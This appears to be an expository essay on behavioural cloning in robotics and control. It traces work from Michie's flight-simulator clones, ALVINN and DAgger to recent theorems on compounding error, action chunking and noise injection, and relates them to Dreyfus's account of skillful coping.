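$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

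If a trainer has a 70 percent chance of being right on each of 21 visits to a box, a program that copies the majority choice has about a 97 percent chance of being right there. If the trainer's chance is only 30 percent, the program's is about 3 percent. Taking the majority therefore removes erratic mistakes but makes habitual ones permanent. The program can outperform its trainer without learning to do anything the trainer couldn't already do when performing well.

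A clone can also perform worse than the operator because it makes fewer errors. Michie describes a later version of the task in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. The expert kept the cart near the middle, and small errors and corrections carried it back and forth across the line. The clone also stayed near the middle but balanced the pole so steadily that the cart rarely crossed, so it scored badly. A person who noticed the score would have started moving the cart, but Michie remarks that nobody had told the clone "what else besides mimicry is the object of its exercise".

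### Learning to fly

*Learning to Fly* (1992), by Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Michie, applied cloning to a much more complex task. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes this work in detail.

Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, using a mouse as the control stick and the keyboard for thrust and flaps. The route had seven stages:

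1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly to a set distance from the start.
3. Turn toward a particular point in the scenery.
4. Turn back toward the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend.
7. Land.

Whenever a pilot changed a control, the computer logged the new setting and the state of the aircraft, such as its speed, altitude and angles. A flight produced up to 1,000 of these records, and the full set contained about 90,000.

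The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because people can fly the same route in different ways. One pilot might hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, and another by repeatedly tipping the nose up and down. For each stage of the flight, the researchers trained four decision trees, one each for the elevators, the rollers (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps. Each pilot's 28 trees together formed an autopilot modeled on that person.

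Some of the trees were very simple. One pilot's takeoff rule was, in effect, to pull back hard on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose had risen four degrees. The nose usually kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot managed, because the autopilot also reproduced a human reaction delay. The researchers had to estimate that delay. They paired each action with the state of the plane some time earlier, when the pilot had presumably noticed whatever prompted it, but they couldn't know what the pilot had reacted to.

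Turning shows how separate rules can produce coordinated flying. For a left turn, one tree banked the plane until it had tilted far enough. Another pulled back on the stick when the plane was tilted, and pulled harder for a steeper tilt. Neither tree referred to the other, but the second responded to the angle that the first changed, so the plane made a proper turn although no part of the program represented one. This is rather like the soap film example that Dreyfus borrowed from Merleau-Ponty, and it supports Dreyfus's view that fluent action doesn't need to be guided by a picture of the result.

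The autopilots also flew more smoothly than the people they copied, which Michie's group called the clean-up effect. The logs contained many inconsistent actions, as well as corrections that pilots made only because their attention had lapsed. The researchers pruned the trees by removing small branches, and these actions largely disappeared. They pruned each tree until it could no longer control the plane, then used the smallest version that still worked.

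The logging method may also have made the best pilots a poor source of training data. The log recorded an event only when a control moved, and a pilot who flies economically makes few corrections, so the log would have captured very little of the skill of avoiding trouble. A clumsier pilot would have drifted off course more often and so given more examples of recovering. That would count against the idea that a copy inherits skill in proportion to its demonstrator's skill, and it would fit the suspicion of Zhao and colleagues that imperfect demonstrations may be worth keeping.

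The clean-up effect adds to the difficulty. A correction after a lapse looks like noise if the aim is to reproduce the average flight, but it may be the only example of how to recover when the plane is badly out of position.

Trees trained in this way could also reverse cause and effect. The thrust trees, for example, had airspeed among their inputs. High thrust and high airspeed tend to go together because thrust makes a plane go faster, so a tree could often predict the thrust setting correctly from airspeed. In flight, though, such a rule might keep a slow plane slow by setting low thrust whenever airspeed was low. Later researchers studied this kind of error as causal confusion.

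The log also left out what the pilots were looking at, although the task depended on it. The pilots had instructions to steer toward a point in the scenery, start the long turn at the last grid line on the ground, and aim for a spot near the beginning of the runway. The computer recorded distances and angles instead of these landmarks. These substitutes were good enough on a fixed route, where the last grid line was always about 42,000 feet out, but if someone had moved the line, a pilot could still have followed the same instructions.

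The clones also relied on the researchers, who divided the flight into stages and hand-wrote the code that determined when to switch from one set of trees to the next. So it's fair to say that the clones learned to carry out each stage of a flight, but not to fly a route.

### Clones away from their training data

In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (1994), Michie and Camacho extended the method to a simulated F-16 fighter. Their autopilot combined 72 learned behaviors and controlled the plane more tightly than the person who had supplied the data. But in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (2001), Camacho and Brazdil wrote that both the 1992 and the 1994 experiments had revealed a lack of robustness.

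Tanja Urbancic and Ivan Bratko reviewed the field in 1994, covering pole balancing, flight, the scheduling of telephone lines and their own work on a simulated crane. As Michie summarizes the review, researchers had produced successful clones and seen the clean-up effect in all four tasks. The best clones always came from one person's data. But no method reliably produced a working clone from a given set of recordings, and the clones typically performed badly when the task changed. They also gave only limited insight into the operator's strategy, because they didn't capture the operator's goals or understanding of cause and effect.

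The finding about single operators is evidence against the idea that skill accumulates with more data. Two good pilots can respond differently to the same state, just as one person folding a shirt may take a sleeve by the cuff and another at the shoulder. A decision tree trained on both pilots may switch between their methods halfway through a maneuver.

Bain and Sammut attribute the brittleness to the clones' lack of goals. A basic clone maps situations to actions, so in a situation unlike any in its data, it cannot work out which action would bring about a desired result and can fail entirely. They say that training with added noise helps to some extent. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko tried to learn the path an operator steered separately from how the system responds to its controls. This usually worked better than cloning the actions directly, presumably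 because a controller that has both can look for an action that leads back to the path.

The flight clones give mixed evidence about disposition. They responded to the state of the plane, which record-playback could not do, and some of their responses fitted together well. But their readiness to respond seems to have been limited to situations close to those their pilots had recorded.

### ALVINN and the driver who never swerved

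ALVINN, a road-following system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the same difficulty in 1991. Its neural network learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van from camera images recorded while a person drove. The network, which Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, was tiny by present standards. It had 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 image, five hidden units, and 30 outputs, each representing a steering direction. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at about four miles an hour, it could steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour along stretches of road that were not in its training data.

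Dean Pomerleau noticed that a competent driver keeps to the center of the road, so the network's training examples would not show how to return there. Once the network steered for itself, it would sometimes stray and need to correct its course. The mathematics of how such errors compound came later. A driver could have demonstrated recoveries by swerving on purpose, but a network that copied everything would have learned to swerve as well.

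He solved the problem in software. For each camera image, the computer made 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a meter. It moved nearby parts of the road more than distant ones, so the new images showed roughly what the camera would have seen if the van had been up to 1.75 meters off its path. The computer then adjusted the driver's steering direction for each image to account for the shift.

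The geometry can be quite simple. On a straight road, a van that is $s$ meters to one side can rejoin the driver's line at a point $L$ meters away by following an arc whose curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{L^{2}}$$

This is a standard formula for following a path, though Pomerleau may not have used it. For a van one meter off its line, aiming 20 meters away gives an arc with a radius of 200 meters, while aiming ten meters away gives a much sharper arc with a radius of 50 meters. In such a scheme, the engineer has to choose $L$, which determines how sharply the van returns to its line. Five minutes of centered driving doesn't show how sharply the driver would have steered back.

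The driver knew how to return to the line after straying from it, but the recordings only showed the line to follow. The van did acquire a disposition to correct itself, and a passenger might have thought it came from the driver, but it came mostly from Pomerleau's geometry.

An earlier version of ALVINN, trained without a human driver, gives some idea of what the driver added. Pomerleau trained this network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct steering direction. It drove the van along a 400-meter path through the woods at about 3.5 miles an hour, in sunshine, rain and snow. Its weaknesses came largely from the artificial scenes, which took about six hours to generate and didn't always resemble the real road. For example, when the scenes had gentler bends than the test road, the network had trouble with sharp curves. Using a human driver let Pomerleau train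 the network quickly on real roads, and move on to suburban streets and a two-lane highway without having to simulate them. This was a large practical gain, but much of it came from training on real roads rather than from the driver's skill.

The network also learned which features of the road to detect, without the driver or Pomerleau specifying them. On roads with several lanes it developed detectors for the painted lines, and on single-lane roads it responded to the edges and shape of the road. Dreyfus would probably have found this interesting, since the network learned what was relevant from examples alone, although only in images of roads and only for steering.

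Pomerleau's solution works because an engineer can use geometry to calculate how to return to the lane from any displacement. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a crumpled shirt. Shifting the picture is easy, but nobody has a formula for how the operator's hands should have moved if the left sleeve had been inside out.

### Copying corrections

The model of skill in Camacho (1998), *Inducing Models of Human Control Skills*, offers another way to provide recovery. Earlier clones learned which control setting went with which situation. Camacho doubted that people memorize settings in this way, and proposed that they leave the controls alone while things are going well and otherwise make a correction, wait for it to take effect, and correct again. In simplified form:

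$$\Delta\text{control} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the situation is acceptable} \\ f(\text{state}, \text{goals}, \text{other controls}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One set of trees learned from the pilot when to act, and another learned how large a change to make. This comes close to maximal grip, because a departure from the right position prompts a correction. But in Camacho's model the flight plan supplies the right position as a list of numbers for altitude, climb rate and bank angle, whereas Dreyfus's tennis player has no such list.

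Camacho and Brazdil tested the model on level left turns in a simulated F-16. Camacho flew 90 of them himself, with randomly chosen targets, and used half to train the clone. He flew by instruments alone with the scenery switched off, to reduce the chance that he would respond to something missing from the log. The clone completed all 90 turns without crashing. It strayed about 35 feet from the target altitude on average, compared with his 22, but it held the climb rate and bank angle more closely than he did. A clone built with a different tree-building program held all three more closely than he did.

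These results show that the model worked well across a range of targets. They are weaker evidence of how well it handled disturbances, because the turns were of the same kind as those in the training data and Camacho had kept the plane within set safety limits throughout.

### How far single cases can go

One working clone, such as the pole balancer, would be enough to refute a claim that machines can't acquire any part of a skill that its owner can't put into words. A single failure is less informative, because cloning a different pilot or pruning the trees differently might have worked.

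The reported successes don't show how often cloning works, because researchers tend to report the clones that fly. *Learning to Fly* chose its decision trees by testing them in the same simulator it then used to demonstrate them. Camacho was both the pilot and the researcher, so he may have flown in a way that suited his model, even without meaning to. A clone of a pilot who had never heard of the model would be better evidence.

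It is also hard to divide the credit between operator and engineer in a single case. The flight clones combined a pilot's responses with an engineer's stages, delays and pruning, and a good landing needed all of them. The best evidence comes from changing the engineer's part while keeping the source of the skill much the same. Camacho did roughly this when he replaced memorized settings with corrections, and he reported a considerable increase in robustness. His skill as a pilot presumably hadn't changed much, so much of what the earlier clones lacked was probably a suitable way to represent what he did.

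## Mathematical results on copying errors and DAgger

Suppose a car is $x$ meters from the center of its lane. At each step the steering moves it sideways by $a$ meters, so its next offset is $x + a$. A very good driver starts in the center and stays there, so every recorded pair of offset and action is $(0, 0)$, however long the drive lasts.

A policy cloned from this recording has to steer by 0 when the offset is 0. The rules $a = -0.5x$ and $a = +0.5x$ both do that, so they reproduce every recorded action exactly and keep the car centered as long as nothing disturbs it. If a gust pushes the car 1 meter to the side, the first rule halves the offset at each step, while the second increases it by half. After five steps, the car is 0.03 meters from the center under the first rule and 7.6 meters away under the second.

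So perfect demonstrations don't determine whether the copied policy can recover. The driver would have known which way to steer in a gust but never had to, and another hundred hours of centered driving would only add more copies of $(0, 0)$. If the driver had even once drifted 0.2 meters and steered back by 0.1, the pair $(0.2, -0.1)$ would have ruled out $a = +0.5x$. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN pairs of this kind.

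A real network might also learn $a = 0$ everywhere, which fits the recording too and would leave the car permanently a meter off center. Whichever rule it learns, its response to the gust comes from quirks of the training method, not from the driver.

### Why errors compound

A cloned policy's own small errors can take it off course, even without a disturbance such as a gust. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those a policy brings about by its own actions. Compounding error is the growth of mistakes when one error leads the policy into unfamiliar situations, where it makes further errors.

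In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ is the clone, and $T$ is the number of steps in the task. $J$ is the expected total cost, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for every step a car spends off the road). The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

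One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can slip. The probability that it leaves the demonstrator's course at some point in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other factor comes from the number of steps that a slip can affect. Once off course, the clone may be in a situation the data never covered, where $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure how it will behave. At worst it incurs the maximum penalty at every remaining step, and there are at most $T$ of those, so the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$. A program that labels photographs can expect only $T\varepsilon$ mistakes in $T$ photographs, because mislabeling one doesn't change the next.

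The quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous answer. In effect, one slip makes all the following answers wrong until another slip corrects them. If the program slips at one step in a thousand on average, his formula gives about 92 wrong answers in 500 steps. The same program would average half a wrong answer if it were given the correct previous answer each time.

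### DAgger

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm in which the learner acts while the data is being collected and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert has control with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner has it otherwise.
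3. Let $\pi_i$ attempt the task for $T$ steps, one or more times.
4. For every situation $s$ that came up, record the action $\pi^*(s)$ that the expert would take there, whatever the learner actually did.
5. Add these pairs to $D$ and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $D$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

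In the simplest version, $\beta_1$ is 1 and every later $\beta_i$ is 0. The first round is plain behavior cloning. In later rounds, the learner chooses every action, and the expert only records what it would have done in the states the learner visits.

DAgger would correct the toy car's bad rule once something moved the car off center. A learner that followed $a = +0.5x$ from an offset of 0.1 meters would drift to 0.15 and then 0.225, and the expert would label those three positions with the actions $-0.05$, $-0.075$ and $-0.1125$. After retraining, the learner would steer toward the center. But if nothing moved the car during the learner's runs, it would stay at 0 and DAgger would collect only $(0, 0)$ again. DAgger collects labels only for situations the learner reaches in training, which may not include every situation it meets later.

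The guarantee for DAgger is that at least one policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The new error rate, $\varepsilon_N$, is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the situations visited over all $N$ rounds. $O(1)$ stands for a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately.

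The term $uT\varepsilon_N$ can be derived by starting with the expert doing the whole task, then giving the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each additional step adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. After all $T$ steps are handed over, the added cost is at most $uT$ times the rate of disagreement.

DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on how well the expert can repair a mistake. When a car drifts toward the edge of a wide road, a good driver can bring it back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But no expert can repair the mistake if a robot drops a wine glass, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

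For a task of 500 steps, with an error rate of 0.001 and a $u$ of 4, the leading term is $500^2 \times 0.001 = 250$ for cloning and $4 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 2$ for DAgger. This comparison uses 0.001 for two different error rates. Cloning's $\varepsilon$ is the error on situations that the expert got into, while DAgger's $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of a single policy on all the situations that a series of half-trained learners got into, which are messier and more varied. The two terms would be equal if $\varepsilon_N$ were 0.125, so DAgger still has the better guarantee if the learner makes up to 125 times as many errors on these harder situations, provided that the $O(1)$ term is small.

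### The driving game and two other tests

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering with a joystick. The learner was a simple linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 pairs of screen images and steering commands. The researchers counted how often the kart fell off.

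Plain cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover. Ross and Bagnell's earlier algorithm, SMILe, also gathers data from the learner's own runs but produces a random mixture of policies. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice a lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. At five decisions a second, 15 laps of data come to about 50 minutes of driving.

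The guarantee doesn't really explain this success. The number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. A lap is about 1,000 steps, so 15 rounds is far fewer than the theorem would suggest, although the theorem leaves out constants. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which suits this linear rule much better than it suits a neural network.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so it was never pressed against one. The cloned policy often was, and it stayed there until time ran out. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same way at first, but the planner supplied the actions needed to get free. The best version, in which the planner kept control for part of the early rounds, covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. The planner's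 share of control freed Mario and produced more varied data. Handing control entirely to the learned policy after the first round gave an average distance of 2,980.

In the third test, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next. DAgger helped much less here, raising the share of letters read correctly from 83.6 percent with ordinary training to 85.5 percent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input, so errors compound much less.

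### When plain cloning avoids the penalty

For more than a decade, the usual lesson from these results was that cloning gets quadratically worse with the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the same objective that Ai and colleagues state for $\pi_{0.7}$. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

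$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is expected reward, so higher is better. $R$ is the maximum total reward for a run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the length of the task.

The idea is to count whole runs instead of steps. Until the clone first departs from the expert, the two are in identical situations, so the chance of a departure at some point in the run is the same whichever one is in control. Recorded runs also make it easy to detect a policy that departs often. If a candidate would depart from the expert at some point in 5 percent of runs, its chance of matching 200 recorded runs from start to finish is $0.95^{200}$, or less than one in 28,000, however long the runs are.

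If the robot earns one point at the end for folding the shirt, then $R$ is 1 and the shortfall doesn't grow with the length of the task. If it can earn a point at every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much slower than $T^2$. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this in general.

The result requires that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the same parameters control every step, as they do in most modern policies. If the network can only approximate the expert, the penalty for longer tasks can return. Learning is also slower when the expert's actions vary. When every step counts, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with $T^2$ again, even for interactive methods. Teleoperators do vary, and because they respond to things the log leaves out, a policy trained only on the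 log may be unable to represent what they do.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues cloned neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, giving each clone its expert's architecture so that it could represent the expert exactly. The clones' shortfall relative to their experts stayed about the same as the task got longer for a simulated two-legged walker and for the Atari game Beamrider. The shortfall grew with sequence length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

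Foster and colleagues also describe two cases in which interaction does help, though they admit both are somewhat contrived. In the first, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first move is simple. A cloner has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction. In the second, a single situation would reveal which of two possible experts the learner is copying, but the expert never enters it. A learner that deliberately visits that situation can find out almost immediately, while plain cloning and DAgger cannot.

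A policy can meet the guarantee and still lack anything like maximal grip, because the guarantee covers only runs under the same conditions as the demonstrations. In the toy example, the rule $a = +0.5x$ satisfies it perfectly as long as no gust arrives, since the clone does exactly what the driver does and earns the same reward.

### Actions that a clone can only approximate

Games like Beamrider have few buttons, so a clone can often press the same one as the expert. A robot's commands are usually quantities such as joint angles, which a network almost never matches exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this for a simple case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner can approximate a smooth curve to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, but in the worst case its estimate is exactly right essentially nowhere. If any difference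 counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless because the total loss over a run can't exceed $T$.

Tiny differences can grow, so they can't simply be ignored. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that are stable in a strong sense: if two runs start a distance $d$ apart and receive the same inputs, then after $t$ steps they are at most $C\rho^t d$ apart, for some constant $C$ and some $\rho$ below 1. The toy car under $a = -0.5x$ is an example, with $\rho = 0.5$. They assume the system has this property both when nobody controls it and when the expert does.

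An expert with this kind of stability recovers from disturbances, so the property is fairly close to a mathematical version of maximal grip, though it leaves out the felt tension. The question of inheritance can then be stated exactly as whether a clone that closely matches a stable expert's recorded actions will also be stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it need not. For some problems, the error of any smooth, simple policy learned from the recordings is at least a constant times

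$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ c\}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is roughly the lowest error achievable on the expert's own data from $n$ demonstrations, and $c$ is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, that produce the same recordings, much as the two rules for the toy car fit the same drive.

In a simple instance of the construction, the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the informative recordings contain only states in which $x$ is 0. The expert's actions there cancel the effect of $y$ on $x$, and a good clone copies this. The clone must also respond to $x$ with some strength $k$, but the recordings don't determine $k$. In one world each step multiplies an error in $x$ by $1.5 + k$, and in the other by $k - 0.875$. The error shrinks in the first world only if $k$ is between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and in the second only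 if $k$ is between $-0.125$ and $1.875$, so no value works in both. The best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, still lets the error grow by about 19 percent a step in either world. The two experts use $-1.5$ and $0.875$, and each removes the error in one step in its own world.

In simulations of a system like this, Simchowitz and colleagues found that as training went on, the clone made larger errors when it ran on its own, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. A developer who checked only the held-out error would have thought the clone was improving. Random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the system damps disturbances by itself if nothing interferes.

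If the system can be unstable without the expert's control, the error of any method that learns only from the expert's recordings can double at every step, because the recordings don't contain the information needed to prevent it. Ignoring constants, 14 doublings are enough to bring an error of one part in ten thousand to the maximum.

More complicated policies can sometimes avoid the problem in stable systems. One example in the paper is a policy with memory, for a case in which the learner has no information about whether the system pushes an offset in the same direction or flips it. The policy acts once and identifies the kind of system by comparing the result with its action. It can then cancel the error exactly. No fixed response copied from the recordings could use the effects of its own action to recover in this way.

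### Action chunks and added noise

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze two common practices in robot learning that also limit compounding error.

In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and executes several of them before using a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a system that is stable without the policy's help, long enough chunks keep the policy's total error within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task is. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react to its own mistakes and so can't amplify them, and the system has time to damp them. Predicting several actions but executing only one before the next observation doesn't give this protection. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly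 longer chunks greatly improved success.

This result fits awkwardly with Dreyfus's account of coping, because his expert driver responds to the situation continuously, whereas the clone can do better by not responding to it for short stretches. The stability also comes from outside the demonstrator, and on a robot arm the source is usually a low-level controller that keeps pulling the gripper toward its commanded position. That controller can correct the gripper's position, but presumably not a fold that has slipped out of the gripper.

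For systems that aren't stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert acts. In some of the demonstrations, the computer adds a small random disturbance $z_t$ to each command before it reaches the system:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma z_t\big)$$

Here $f$ describes how the system responds to a command, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. The recording contains the expert's intended action, $\pi^*(x_t)$, without the noise. In the toy case, noise in the steering would repeatedly push the car a few centimeters to the side, and the driver's corrections would soon rule out $a = +0.5x$.

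The noise works well because the system amplifies it in the same directions as it would a clone's errors, so the extra data covers the deviations that matter most. Some demonstrations should still be free of noise. If all of them are noisy, they drift from the expert's normal course, and even a clone that fits them perfectly inherits the drift.

This approach needs only one round of data collection, and the learner never has to act during it. In a simulation of a running two-legged "cheetah", adding enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. In a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, which could do worse because its early policies performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction with the expert isn't necessary for near-optimal imitation, as long as the expert recovers from disturbances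 and the system is smooth.

### From worst cases to shirts

A lower bound of this kind proves that a method fails on some task, but it doesn't establish whether folding shirts is such a task. In Zhao and colleagues' shirt-hanging policy, which generated movements in chunks, errors clearly didn't always grow until the task failed.

The upper bounds are hard to apply for a different reason. They depend on quantities such as $u$, $\rho$ and the clone's ability to represent the expert, which nobody can measure directly by watching a person steer a pair of robot arms. The person's response also depends on what they remember, feel and intend, whereas most of the theorems treat the expert as a fixed function from the current state to an action.

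The bounds of Ross and colleagues hold for any cost between 0 and 1, including costs that nobody measured during training. A clone that nearly always does what a careful helper would do, in the situations the clone itself reaches, will therefore hurt people almost as rarely as the helper does, even if nobody wrote down a penalty for causing pain.

### Two readings of DAgger

One can read DAgger as only a way to fill gaps in the data, with the learner's mistakes showing where the gaps are and the expert's answers filling them. One can also read it as a discovery that a learner has to acquire skill in situations its own actions create, and that the expert has to judge those situations live because the recorded demonstrations didn't contain that judgment. The second reading is closer to Dreyfus's intentional arc.

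A thought experiment supports the gap-filling reading. Suppose that after DAgger has finished, someone trains a new network, which has never driven a kart, on the whole dataset. Training uses only the recorded pairs, so the new network should end up about as good as the one whose mistakes produced them. A trainee painter wouldn't become as good as another trainee just by getting a complete list of that trainee's mistakes and corrections. Painters gain something from making the mistakes themselves that DAgger's learner doesn't seem to need.

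The results on added noise support the same conclusion. If the expert can supply the necessary corrections while responding to random disturbances, the learner doesn't have to create the situations that need correcting. Foster and colleagues' proof that interaction gives no general advantage also supports this conclusion, but only for networks that can represent the expert.

The situations the learner itself reaches still matter in practice. Small disturbances produce situations close to the expert's course, and the theory behind them assumes a clone that already follows that course fairly well. The Mario planner jumps so early that a little noise on its buttons would probably seldom leave Mario pressed against a wall, and when it did, the planner would get him out immediately. The importance of this situation became clear only from watching a bad learner. So the worse the learner, the more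 useful it is to see where it goes, even if another network could later learn from the same data.

The claim about the expert's live judgment is better supported. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some unstable systems, no method can recover the missing responses from clean recordings. DAgger and added noise both address this by collecting new responses from the expert in situations the expert wouldn't have entered undisturbed. Someone who has the skill must supply these responses unless an engineer can calculate them, as Pomerleau did for ALVINN. Once supplied, they can be stored in a recording.

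DAgger's learner is still not much like Dreyfus's, because the training step uses only what the expert would have done just before the kart fell off the track, not the fact that it fell. The method also works whether or not the expert copes skillfully in Dreyfus's sense. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that chose its actions by simulating their consequences, which is close to the opposite of skillful coping, and the learner still picked up its responses without difficulty.

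Human experts may find it unnatural to provide the labels DAgger needs. After the first round of the simplest version, the learned policy drives the kart while the person indicates the right steering. Because their steering has no effect, they can't feel their way to the right position as Dreyfus's tennis player does, and their labels may differ from what they would do if they were driving. Adding noise avoids this problem because the expert stays in control and can feel each correction take effect.

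## Experiments on what the recording leaves out

Someone pressing a plug into a socket works largely by feel. They shift the plug a little when the pins catch on the rim and stop pushing when it is fully in. If they do the same job through a robot, some of these sensations never reach them, and others reach them but not the computer that logs their commands. These two kinds of loss affect a policy copied from the recording differently.

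### From the fingertips to the log

The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, according to research that the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). When a glass begins to slip, the hand tightens its grip about 74 milliseconds later, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robots could borrow from the nervous system. Corrections based on sight take at least 100 milliseconds.

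Sight is a poor substitute for touch in other ways too. People with anesthetized fingertips still press too hard and drop things, even when they can see their hands. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This took her seven seconds normally and about four times as long with numb fingertips, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

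With a typical leader arm and cameras, the losses look roughly like this:

| What guides a person's own hands | What a teleoperator has | What the log has |
|---|---|---|
| Touch on the skin | Little or nothing from the robot | Usually nothing |
| Force in the muscles | The weight of the leader arm, but seldom the robot's load | A rough trace |
| Sense of limb position | The position of their own arms | The robot's joint angles |
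| Gaze and head movement | Both, within the view they have | Nothing, unless a device tracks them |
| Anticipation | What they expect to happen next | The timing of their commands |
| The reason for the action | Their whole purpose | At most a written instruction |

Recorded positions can carry a trace of force because of how most robot arms work. The operator or the policy commands a position, and motors push toward it with a force that grows with the remaining distance. An operator who squeezes a cup closes the leader gripper further than the robot's gripper can close. If the log includes both the commanded position and the position reached, the difference gives some idea of how hard the robot was squeezing, though a light touch is probably too faint to distinguish from noise.

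Anticipation is harder to recover because people judge what an object is made of before they lift it and set their grip in advance. The cause of a firm grip may therefore be a guess about weight that isn't in the data. In *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask how a robot could learn the intentions behind people's movements as well as the movements, which they treat as a problem that would remain even if humanoid robots reached human-level motor skill.

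An omission harms a copy only if the missing thing guided the demonstrator. Let $o$ be what the log holds, $u$ what it leaves out, and $a$ the demonstrator's action. The omission is harmless to the copy when

$$P(a \mid o, u) = P(a \mid o)$$

On a teleoperation rig without touch feedback, the operator can't feel the cloth, so no action in the log has a hidden tactile cause. The operator may fold badly for lack of touch, and the policy will copy the bad folding. Gaze can be a hidden cause, because an operator who glances at a collar and then reaches for it is guided by the glance, but the log shows only the reach.

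### Coping through a rig

Coeckelbergh (2018) develops Dreyfus's account of tools in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*. One of his examples, which Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty, is a blind man's stick. The man notices the stick's shape and weight when he runs his hand along it, but when he walks with it he notices the curb. The stick has become a "transparent access to objects". People notice a tool again when it fails, as when a computer crashes.

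A teleoperation rig can presumably become transparent in the same way. A beginner thinks about the leader arm, while an operator like Flores, who uses a robot to pour coffee all day, can focus on the cup. The recording then contains the coping of a person using a rig, who approaches slowly, watches for signs of contact that fingers would have felt, and chooses grips that two metal jaws can hold.

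The analogy with the stick fails in an important way, because a stick transmits the force of the curb to the palm, while many rigs transmit almost no force to the operator. But teleoperation suits cloning well in another way. The policy replaces the person but keeps the robot's arms, grippers and cameras, so it works with the same hardware that touched the cloth during the demonstrations, including that hardware's poor sense of touch.

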